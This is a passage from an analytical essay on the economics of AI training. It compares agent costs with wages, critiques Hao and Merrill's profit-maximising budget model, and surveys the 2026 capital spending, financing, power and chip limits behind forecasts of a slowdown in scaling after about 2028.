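|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $240 | $48 | 50% | $576 |
| Perfect reliability | $240 | $48 | 100% | $288 |
| Price falls 3.3-fold | $72 | $48 | 50% | $240 |
| Price falls tenfold | $24 | $48 | 50% | $144 |
| Price falls tenfold, success drops to 25% | $24 | $48 | 25% | $288 |
| Price falls tenfold, checking takes an hour | $24 | $120 | 50% | $288 |
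| Price falls tenfold, success rises to 90% | $24 | $48 | 90% | $80 |

At the original price, even a model that never failed would cost more than the engineer, so better reliability can't reverse the result. The price would have to fall a little more than 3.3-fold to do so. That would take six to nine months at the rate Epoch AI gives for a fixed ability, but well over two years at Zhu's rate of 40 per cent a year. If the original estimate of GPT-5's price was more than 3.3 times the true price, AI was cheaper from the start.

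Once the price has fallen tenfold, AI still costs more than the engineer if its success rate drops below 30 per cent. Further price cuts save at most $24 per attempt, while checking an attempt costs twice that. An employer therefore gains more from a model that succeeds more often, or from work that is quicker to check, than from cheaper tokens.

*Agent economics*, a rough calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger claim about long jobs. It builds on Ord's idea that an agent's 50 per cent time horizon acts like a half-life, with the chance of success halving each time the job gets longer by that amount. If so, the number of attempts needed per success grows exponentially with the length of the job, while the cost of a person grows only in proportion to it. When an hour of the agent's work costs an eighth of the wage, AI breaks even on jobs three half-lives long,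 ignoring the cost of checking. Halving the price raises that limit to four half-lives, while doubling the half-life raises it to six of the original half-lives. With a half-life of one hour, only about one attempt in a trillion at a 40-hour job would succeed, and no plausible price cut would make AI cheaper than a person.

This is too pessimistic for supervised work, because it assumes that one mistake ruins the whole job and the agent has to start again. An employer can split a long job into stages and check each one before starting the next. The cost then grows in proportion to the length of the job, as it does for a person, but somebody has to do the checking. The Center for AI Safety's finding that models did no worse on longer freelance projects is also evidence against a fixed half-life.

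## Finding the level of spending at which training stops paying

An employer can compare the cost of an AI system's work with a wage, but the developer has to decide how much to spend on training before the system exists. To make the most profit, the developer should increase that spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to expected gross profit, which is what customers will pay for the model minus the cost of running it.

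Suppose a $1 billion training run produces a model that earns $10 billion in gross profit over its lifetime, and each 1 per cent of extra training compute raises that profit by 0.3 per cent (an elasticity of 0.3). Ten times the compute would then double gross profit.

| Training cost | Gross profit | Left after training | Added by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $3.00 |
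| $4.8 billion | $16.0 billion | $11.2 billion | $1.00 |
| $10 billion | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $0.60 |
| $30 billion | $27.7 billion | −$2.3 billion | $0.28 |

The developer makes the most profit by spending $4.8 billion on training. If it spends $10 billion, it still earns back twice what it spent, but its profit is lower. So a model can be profitable even if its developer spent too much on training it.

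If the elasticity, ε, stays constant, the best budget is always ε times gross profit. Better technology raises it, because the same money then buys a better model. With *E* for hardware price-performance and *A* for algorithmic efficiency, the best budget is proportional to

(*E* × *A*)^(ε/(1 − ε))

If *E* improves 1.37-fold in a year and *A* improves threefold, the best budget in the example grows about 1.8-fold, from $4.8 billion to $8.8 billion. The best budget is smaller if other costs rise with the size of the run. If every dollar of final training required another three dollars of experiments, the best final run would cost about $660 million instead of $4.8 billion.

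Nobody has measured ε for an AI developer. The most careful attempt to derive it from theory is the one by Hao and Merrill.

### A theory of the profit-maximising developer

Hao and Merrill imagine one company that trains a language model and sells its output by the token. The model's quality *q* is the smaller of *aN*^α and *bD*^α, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Quality therefore keeps rising only if parameters and training text grow together. They set α at about 0.3, close to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. Doubling quality then takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or 100 times the compute.

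Each potential customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. Somebody who wants help with emails may be happy with a weak model, while a hospital may need one that almost never makes a mistake. The number of customers whose minimum is close to *q* is proportional to 1/*q*^(1+γ), so γ sets how fast demand flattens as models improve:

- At γ = −1, every equal step in quality brings in the same number of new customers.
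- At γ = 0, every doubling of quality does.
- Above zero, each doubling brings in fewer customers than the one before, and the price customers will pay approaches a limit.

The highest price anyone will pay for a token is ω*f*(*q*), where *f*(*q*) is (1 − *q*^−γ)/γ, or the natural logarithm of *q* when γ is zero. The price falls by δ for each additional token sold. If the company sells *t* tokens, its profit is

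[ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*]*t* − (6*ND* + 2*Nt*)/*E*

The first term is revenue, 6*ND*/*E* is the cost of training, and 2*Nt*/*E* is the cost of running the model. A developer can sell more tokens at a higher price if its model is better, so gross profit grows roughly with the square of *f*(*q*).

This is enough to show that the best training run has a finite size when technology does not improve. Even at γ = −1, the most generous value that Hao and Merrill allow, a model ten times as large with ten times the text costs 100 times as much to train and earns about four times as much, which is an elasticity of 0.3, as in the example above. For values of γ between −1 and 0, the elasticity is approximately −αγ, so it falls to 0.15 at γ = −0.5 and approaches zero as γ does.

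Hao and Merrill don't estimate ω or δ, which set the size of the market, so their theory can't give the best budget in dollars, only the rate at which it grows as technology improves. They derive upper bounds on that rate and compare them with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year. The bound is 7.59-fold a year at γ = −1, fivefold at about γ = −0.77, and 4.11-fold at γ = 0, which they treat as a reasonable but very uncertain default. They conclude that compute has been growing too fast to maximise profit under most assumptions about demand, but not if demand hardly flattens.

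### Recomputing the growth rates

The comparison mixes units, because Hao and Merrill's bounds apply to growth in dollars spent, while the fivefold growth is in operations. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, fivefold growth in operations requires only 3.65-fold growth in dollars. That is below the 4.11-fold bound, so their finding that growth is too fast at γ = 0 no longer follows. The break-even value of γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.62.

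The bounds are also too loose to support a strong conclusion. As γ approaches zero, the general formula gives 1.37-fold growth, but the separate formula for γ = 0 gives 4.11-fold. Demand changes smoothly as γ passes through zero, so the best rate of growth can't suddenly triple there, and the higher bound must be far above the true optimum. Growth may therefore be too fast even when it is below an upper bound. Hao and Merrill expect that somebody could find tighter bounds.

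They also miscalculate growth at γ = −1, where their formula gives 8.62-fold, not 7.59-fold. Their proof of the bound works only when γ is positive. When γ is negative, as it is at the break-even value, the last step starts from an inequality that holds for every model size and so rules none out. Solving directly for the best budget confirms that the bound still holds.

The most serious problem is how they account for algorithmic progress. They take Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and raise *a* and *b* by the square root of three each. But *a* and *b* multiply quality, whereas Epoch AI's figure measures the fall in compute needed to reach a given quality. Without better algorithms, raising quality by the square root of three would take 6.2 times the parameters and 6.2 times the text, or 39 times the compute. They therefore give the company in their calculation a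 39-fold gain in efficiency every year instead of a threefold one.

The last column of this table uses a threefold gain and solves for the best budget directly. All figures are yearly growth in dollars.

| Case | Printed bound | Same formula, recomputed | Best growth with a true threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 | 7.59 | 8.62 | 1.83 |
| γ = 0 | 4.11 | 4.11 | barely above 1 |
| γ = −1, hardware stalled | 4.66 | 4.80 | 1.60 |
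| γ = 0, hardware stalled | 3.00 | 3.00 | barely above 1 |

Hao and Merrill are still right that the best training run is finite at any given level of technology and grows as technology improves. The case for their suspicion that training has grown too fast is stronger than they made it, since even at γ = −1 the best budget grows only half as fast as the 3.65-fold trend. But their claim that demand which hardly flattens would justify the trend does not hold. Justifying it would take an elasticity of about 0.48, so that ten times the effective compute tripled gross profit. In their terms, γ would be about −1.6, which means that each step in quality attracts more new customers than the last. They rule this out as unconventional, though they accept that someone who thinks AI is unlike other technologies might choose it.

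This doesn't show that developers already spend too much, because a company that starts far below its best budget should increase spending faster than that budget grows until it catches up. If the best budget grows 1.83-fold a year and actual spending 3.65-fold, a developer that starts at a tenth of its best budget takes more than three years to reach it. The theory also assumes a fixed market, but real customers take years to adopt even the models they already have. If customers were willing to pay 1.6 times as much each year for a model of unchanged quality, 3.65-fold annual growth in spending would be optimal at γ = −1. Demand may well have grown that fast over the past few years, but it can't continue to do so once most of the likely customers have signed up.

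### Scarce text and stalled hardware

In theory, if the company runs out of new text, its best training budget shrinks as chips improve. A larger model is no better without more text, so the supply of text determines the size of the model, and the number of operations grows with the square of the text available. Better chips only make the same run cheaper. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and there is no new text, the best budget falls by 27 per cent a year. The supply of useful text would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to justify fivefold yearly growth in operations.

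This result depends heavily on treating model size and text as perfect complements. Hao and Merrill calculate that model size and text can partly replace each other in the Chinchilla formula, so a developer short of text still gains something from a larger model. The theory also leaves out reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute and needs little new human text. The theory is a good reason not to expect much more spending on pretraining alone, but it is a poor guide to a developer's whole training budget.

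Hao and Merrill consider the simpler case of stalled hardware because the researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2025 that chips are approaching physical limits. If operations per dollar stopped improving, fivefold growth in operations would need fivefold growth in spending, which is more than even the recomputed bound of 4.80-fold. Hao and Merrill are therefore right that the old pace would no longer maximise profit. A developer that kept its spending growing 3.65-fold and let operations grow more slowly than before would stay within that bound but exceed the 1.60-fold rate in the last column.

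### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment, puts the best level of investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The $25 trillion covers chip factories, data centres and research as well as training.

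In GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, aiming to make a typical household as well off as possible over the long run. Investment in AI increases effective compute, which makes more tasks automatable, which raises output. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets the effective compute needed to automate every task at 10^36.5 operations, a figure it takes from Cotra's report. With the default settings, more compute automates nothing new until training reaches roughly 10^30 operations. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of all tasks. The planner therefore faces diminishing returns too, but it invests so much because automation would raise output enormously.

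Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. If full automation is worth the whole $50 trillion a year and is ten years away, getting it one year sooner is worth about $31 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, so spending $25 trillion to do so would be worthwhile. If it is 20 years away, getting it one year sooner is worth only $19 trillion, which is less than the $25 trillion spent.

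Several other assumptions push the figure up:

- The planner counts every benefit to households, while a company counts only what customers pay it.
- By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute each task will take.
- Every task can eventually be automated, including physical work, and software can do it without robots.
- Training data never runs short.

GATE does make it very expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly, but the planner pays anyway.

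Potlogea and Ho tested some of these assumptions. The initial investment hardly changed when they accounted for developers capturing only part of the value of their research. When they added a 50 per cent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, the investment fell from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. That would still be over $16 trillion a year.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that introduced the simulation, lists an immediate investment of 20 per cent of world output among the simulation's "unrealistic predictions", and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace all labour without extra equipment. Epoch AI's guide to the simulation adds that the results are not its forecasts and that some may come from errors in the numerical optimisation. Potlogea and Ho could not find the main reason actual investment is so much lower. They suggested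 that investors may see something the simulation leaves out, but still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

GATE is weak evidence about the spending ceiling, because its planner doesn't have to earn its money back. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that the paper doesn't treat the planner's choice as a proxy for what a market would do. GATE mainly shows that hardly any training bill would be too high if full automation were known to be within reach, but investors don't know that it is.

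Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is much more restrained. It expects the largest models of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models when it was written. It calls spending on that scale "potentially justified".

### Altman's claim about the value of intelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known argument that spending on training is still far below the level at which it stops paying. In *Three Observations*, a 2025 blog post, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

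If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same step in intelligence. The value of a training run must then also grow tenfold per step to keep up with its cost. Value that doubles with each step grows exponentially but soon falls behind. If value grows super-exponentially, the multiple itself rises without limit, so value eventually overtakes cost, though it may fall behind first. For example, suppose a $1 billion run is worth $10 billion, and the next four steps multiply its value by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The run at the second step would cost $100 billion and be worth $80 billion, and the run at the third would cost $1 trillion and be worth $640 billion. The run at the fourth would cost $10 trillion and be worth $10.24 trillion.

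| Cost of the run | Value | Net |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $80 billion | −$20 billion |
| $1 trillion | $640 billion | −$360 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $240 billion |

In this example, investors who fund one run at a time would stop after the second, even though Altman's claim would be true. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would shrink the losses in the middle, and might remove them. But even if the claim is true, it's possible that no one would pay for the steps that lead to the large gains.

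The value of AI cannot keep up with the cost of training forever, because it is ultimately limited by the size of the world economy. It would only have to keep up until AI could replace or multiply workers, but there is no direct evidence that it does. In Merali's experiment with translators, ten times the training compute was associated with 16 per cent higher earnings per minute. If developers' gross profit rose by the same proportion, the elasticity would be about 0.065, far below the 1 needed for value to keep up with cost. The figure for the whole market is probably higher, since better models also attract people who had no use for the earlier ones.

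Hao and Merrill note that Altman has a stake in the argument, and they doubt that the claim about value is well defined. They also show that he doesn't need that claim to defend exponential growth in spending. If hardware and algorithms improve exponentially, spending can grow exponentially and still maximise profit even when returns diminish, though it grows more slowly than the industry's spending has.

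The falling costs Altman describes are a problem for a developer that has to recover what it spent on a training run. Suppose a new model earns $10 billion a year at first, and competition then drives its price down tenfold a year. If customers kept using the same amount, the model would earn only about $4.3 billion over its life. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use, but usage would have to grow tenfold a year just to keep revenue level.

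### What rivals do to the ceiling

Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly and acknowledge that competitors could change the result. A monopolist gains from a better model only if customers buy more or pay more. A developer with rivals can also gain by taking their customers, so it has a reason to spend more than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Suppose two developers each choose between a $5 billion training run and a $10 billion one. Using the figures from the first example, the market yields about $16 billion in gross profit if the best model comes from the smaller run and $20 billion if it comes from the larger one. The developers split the market equally if their models are equally good; otherwise, the one with the better model takes 80 per cent. The table shows what one developer has left after paying for training.

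| | Rival spends $5 billion | Rival spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends $5 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Developer spends $10 billion | $6 billion | $0 |

The larger run is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both choose it and make nothing. Each would have made $3 billion if both had held back. A company that owned the whole market would train one model for $5 billion and keep $11 billion. Rational developers can therefore spend more than would maximise their combined profit, even without a bubble.

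Price competition has the opposite effect. If two models are equally good, customers can bargain, and developers may capture little of the models' value. Suppose this halves gross profit whenever the models are equal. A developer that matches a rival's $10 billion training run then loses $5 billion, and would do better to leave the market. *Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI growth and renewable energy, finds that competition can make revenue less responsive to a model's ability, so each developer gains less from further scaling. It also finds that only one developer remains if the market's revenue potential is too small.

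*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models a similar contest over inference compute. Providers take turns adjusting how much compute their models use before answering, until none can gain by changing its own choice. Competition raises the value that users receive and even some providers' profits. A race between developers therefore needn't escalate forever or ruin everybody. But this is limited reassurance about training, because a provider can reverse a decision about inference within days but can't recover the money spent on a finished training run.

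Which effect is stronger depends on how long a lead lasts. Developers have good reason to outspend each other if the best model keeps most of the customers for years, but little reason if cheap imitations appear within months. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast enough to suggest that leads are short, which should discourage spending. Developers may still spend more than current revenue justifies if they think the first to build AI that replaces workers will keep its lead.

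Competition can also raise the industry's total training spending by more than it raises the size of each training run. In the example, it raises the total from $5 billion to $20 billion, split between two similar models that cost $10 billion each. Of the extra $15 billion, $10 billion pays for the duplicate model, and the other $5 billion pays for a larger run that raises gross profit by only $4 billion.

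## Projecting the money, chips and power available

Developers racing each other may want to spend more on training than it will earn back, but they are limited by the money, chips and electricity available. In 2026, spending on AI was growing faster than almost anyone had forecast, and the companies paying for most of it had nearly run out of spare cash.

### What companies spend now

Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading training run costs about $500 million, but this is an outside estimate because developers rarely publish their costs. Later runs will cost more. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, costs $22 billion to $28 billion to build and could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in three and a half months. If the equipment lasts five years, that run would take up about 6 per cent of its life, which is equivalent to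 roughly $1.5 billion of the construction cost, before electricity.

A training run accounts for a tiny part of what the industry buys. Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditure of more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent July to September |
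|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to isolate the AI part by subtracting what the cloud companies were already spending in 2022, then adding spending by private companies and companies outside the United States. It arrives at about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, which is 0.9 per cent of world output and 2,000 times the cost of a $500 million training run. Two cross-checks,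 one from profits and one from trade and investment statistics, give similar totals.

### Cash, debt and revenue

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

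That doesn't put Amazon in any danger, because it owes less than its operations generate in a year. They brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the same period, and Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* puts its net debt, including leases, at $157.7 billion. Oracle is more exposed. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in shares during its 2026 financial year, according to IT-Online, citing the research firm GlobalData.

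Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Lenders have begun to charge more. The extra interest on Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's bonds has risen since October, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies reported by NDTV Profit. The yield on debt from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose from 7.62 to 8.36 per cent. Shareholders have also become more selective. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent the day after its results, while Oracle's rose almost 11 per cent after it said it would limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026).

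LaC News24 also reports that Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, $163 billion more than they can cover, which implies about $1 trillion of cash from operations. They can borrow the $163 billion fairly easily, since the five companies raised more than that in nine months of 2026.

Doubling capital expenditure again in 2028, to $2.3 trillion, would be harder to finance. If cash from operations grew by a fifth, the companies would have to borrow about $1.1 trillion in a single year. The Swiss bank UBS expected all investment-grade borrowers in the United States to issue $1.8 trillion of bonds in 2026, a fifth of it from technology companies, according to Kitco's *UBS lifts forecast for big tech bond sales this year* (2026). A handful of companies would therefore need to borrow about 60 per cent of the amount forecast for that whole market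 in 2026.

Revenue could close the gap, and it is growing quickly. Amazon's cloud business took in $46.0 billion in the quarter, 39 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 per cent and Google Cloud by 103 per cent, to $30.7 billion. These are quarterly company results, which auditors don't check as thoroughly as annual ones. Cloud revenue is also a weaker measure of final demand than it seems, because AI developers are cloud customers and pay part of their bills with investors' money.

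The developers' revenue figures are much less certain. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both companies are private, and annualised figures are extrapolated from a recent month or so of revenue. Even if both reports are right, two of the largest sellers of AI models earn about $135 billion a year between them, in an industry that invests $1 trillion. Investors are therefore counting on a lot of growth, though the comparison is a little unfair because much of the equipment will serve customers for years and some of it improves advertising or search instead of running models for sale.

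### Why the banks expect a slowdown in 2028

In November 2026, UBS forecast AI capital expenditure of $1.0 trillion for 2026, $1.4 trillion for 2027 and $1.5 trillion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. Annual growth would fall from 40 per cent in 2027 to 7 per cent in 2028. Goldman Sachs also forecasts a slowdown, with AI investment rising from 0.9 per cent of world output in 2026 to 1.3 per cent in 2027 and 1.4 per cent in 2028.

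According to an earlier UBS report, covered in ANI's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*, spending growth could peak in 2027 because higher investment strains cash flows and requires more outside finance. Investors also expect the companies' free cash flow to be positive again in 2028, which requires capital expenditure to stop outgrowing cash from operations.

UBS's record is a reason to be careful with these numbers, though. In November 2025, UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* forecast spending of $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion a year by 2030. By the middle of 2026, UBS had raised its 2026 forecast to $820 billion and expected $990 billion in 2027, about three-quarters of its earlier figure for 2030. Goldman Sachs' strategists think the analysts' consensus for 2027 is too low. Forecasts for the year after next tend to flatten because companies haven't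 announced their plans yet, so the 7 per cent is weak evidence of a ceiling, and the borrowing arithmetic is better evidence.

UBS doesn't expect a collapse. Neoclouds, the smaller companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips, account for only 8 per cent of the spending it counts, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80 per cent. It would change its mind if AI developers' revenue growth slowed markedly, if data centres stood partly idle, or if cheaper AI didn't attract enough extra use. It would also reconsider if larger investments stopped producing correspondingly better AI, or if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute.

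UBS also estimated in 2025 that AI could eventually earn $1.5 trillion a year if it automates a third of the world's paid work and its sellers keep 10 per cent of the value, although a tenth of a third of the world's wages is nearly $2 trillion. Either figure is roughly what UBS expects the industry to invest in 2028 alone.

### Railways and telecoms

Past investment booms show how much of its output a country can put into one technology. Goldman Sachs finds that comparable build-outs peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of national output. AI investment is 1.8 per cent of American output in 2026, and Goldman forecasts that it will reach 2.8 per cent in 2028, within that range. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, estimates that British railway building reached a higher share, roughly 7 per cent of national output, in 1847.

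The present boom looks more overextended on Jefferies's measure, which counts all American investment in software and information-processing equipment. That investment reached 5.35 per cent of output in September 2026. The previous record was 4.46 per cent in December 2000, at the end of the telecom and internet boom. But the measure includes a lot of ordinary business software, which companies buy more of than they did in 2000, whether or not AI is in a bubble.

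Investment as a share of output does not show how long the assets last. A railway cutting from the 1840s may still be in use, whereas Alphabet puts about 65 per cent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment that it expects to use for six years. For every trillion dollars the industry invests in those proportions, about $108 billion of equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. An AI boom at 3 per cent of output is therefore harder to sustain than a railway boom of the same size, because after a few years much of the spending only replaces old equipment.

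### Power and chips until 2030

More money allows larger training runs only if enough chips and power are available to buy. Epoch AI estimated each physical limit separately in its 2024 study and found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. It measured chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
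| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, whose largest version Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected that chips would use a quarter of the energy per operation by 2030, that a switch to less precise arithmetic would halve that, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

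The longer runs are the weakest assumption. Training Llama 3.1 took 72 days, so a run three times as long would take seven months, during which competitors could release better algorithms. If developers kept to 100 days, the run would need about 12 gigawatts by the same calculation. That is too much for one campus but within Epoch AI's range for several linked sites.

Construction has kept up with this schedule so far. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, or 35 times the power Llama 3.1 needed. From there, capacity would need to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

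Chips may be a tighter limit than Epoch AI thought. It expected power to run short first, and it identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, as the main obstacles to making more chips. In mid-2026, UBS expected memory prices to rise by 30 to 40 per cent in a quarter, when most analysts had predicted 10 to 15 per cent. Data centres are also behind schedule. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, not because its demand had fallen. UBS thinks such delays, and political opposition to data centres, will spread the spending over more years without reducing it much, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Stock Sell-Off Was A ‘Positioning Reset’*.

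### Longer waits between rounds

Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times argues that growth in training compute will slow even if nothing runs out. A lead time is the wait between planning an AI model and deploying it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy up to a billion dollars' worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion expansion needs new chip factories, which take four or five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so investors who want to see what one round earns before they fund the next must wait longer each time.

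OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's adjusted date is 2035, because delays accumulate. Each 2.2-fold increase takes about four months longer than the one before. The first takes about a year and four months, the second about a year and eight months, and after five increases the delays add up to about five years.

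So the date depends heavily on how quickly lead times grow. Epoch AI says it is plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months to lead times, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of less than two years. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money.

There is no sign of the slowdown yet. OpenAI's compute spending was about $13 billion in mid-2025, and growth of 2.2-fold a year would have taken it to nearly $40 billion by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends about that much. This isn't proof, because it compares two different companies, but the leading developers don't seem to have fallen behind the trend.

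The largest investors are also committing to new spending before they see the results that the argument assumes they will wait for. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion in leases and other obligations that hadn't started. The purchase contracts run for several years and include energy and inventory, so they aren't all for AI chips. Still, Alphabet has committed itself to several rounds of investment at once, which shortens the waits that Epoch AI describes. It also makes a mistake much more expensive, because Alphabet can't easily cancel the later rounds if the earlier ones disappoint.

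### What a dollar of hardware buys

Once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Nesov quotes Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improves 1.39-fold a year after inflation, and he checks it against two generations of Nvidia systems. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip, including networking and buildings, and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. A system from the next generation, Blackwell, cost about $55,000 per chip, and each chip was 2.5 times as fast. Over two years, price-performance therefore improved 1.42-fold a year.

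In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that graphics chips will soon stop offering much more performance for the money. He says their underlying performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on improvements they can make only once. They added circuits specialised for neural-network arithmetic, then faster memory, and then reduced the precision of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. Going below 4 bits would gain little. Moving data between memory and processor has also become the main limit on performance, and it is much harder to improve than the arithmetic. He expects the remaining gains, from better design of whole racks of chips, to run out within a year or two.

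Dettmers is clearly right about precision, and Epoch AI's power estimate counts the switch to 8 bits as a one-off doubling. However, Nesov compares both generations at 16-bit precision and still finds the usual rate of progress. Nesov also suspects that chip progress has always consisted largely of one-off improvements, so running out of the known ones isn't good evidence that engineers won't find others. The price of memory is a more immediate problem, because if a chip's price rises as fast as its performance, a dollar buys no more computation than before.

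The rate at which price-performance improves matters less than spending before 2030. Four years of 1.4-fold annual improvement give a factor of 3.8, which a developer could match by spending 3.8 times as much. Over a longer period the rate matters much more. On a fixed budget, a 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about 23 years at 1.4-fold a year and about 42 years at 1.2-fold, and it would never happen if price-performance stopped improving.

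### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov derives the trend from three training systems. OpenAI's system for GPT-4 performed about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, the largest system of 2024 about 10²⁰, and Abilene in 2026 about 1.1 × 10²¹. This 160-fold increase over four years works out to his figure of 3.55-fold a year. Most of the growth comes from budgets, which have recently grown about 2.35-fold a year. Without budget growth, cheaper hardware alone would take nearly four years to deliver the progress that used to take one, so he expects scaling to be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029.

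Commenters on the essay accepted the slowdown but disputed its size. One started from the supply of chips instead of money, and guessed that factories would keep increasing production 1.3-fold a year while hardware improved 1.2-fold, so compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year. Growth would then be 2.8 times slower, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take 17 years instead of 22 or 23. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 per cent saving would take less than three years off the total.

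Events since he wrote favour his optimistic dates. He called a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible", but it would take less than a tenth of the $1.5 trillion that UBS now forecasts for world AI investment that year. The $770 billion system of 2030 still looks out of reach, because it would take half of that investment if the total stayed at its 2028 level. The rapid growth in training systems will therefore probably continue until about 2029 and then end, unless AI revenue rises enough to pay for the next step.

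The change would also be more gradual than the drop from 3.55 to 1.4 suggests, because companies keep the chips they bought in earlier years. The total stock therefore keeps growing quickly for some time after annual spending levels off. If AI investment follows UBS's forecast and then stays at $1.5 trillion, and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.5-fold in 2027, 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029. A commenter added that AI progress would lag behind compute, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not be obvious in the models until 2031 or 2032.

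### Earlier ceilings

Forecasters have predicted such ceilings before. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), Ryan Carey examined an OpenAI estimate that compute for the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year. Hardware prices were falling far too slowly to offset that growth, so he concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the same trend in *AI and Compute* (2022) and found that by about 2026 a single training run would cost as much as US GDP. They concluded that growth would soon have to slow and that progress would depend more on better algorithms.

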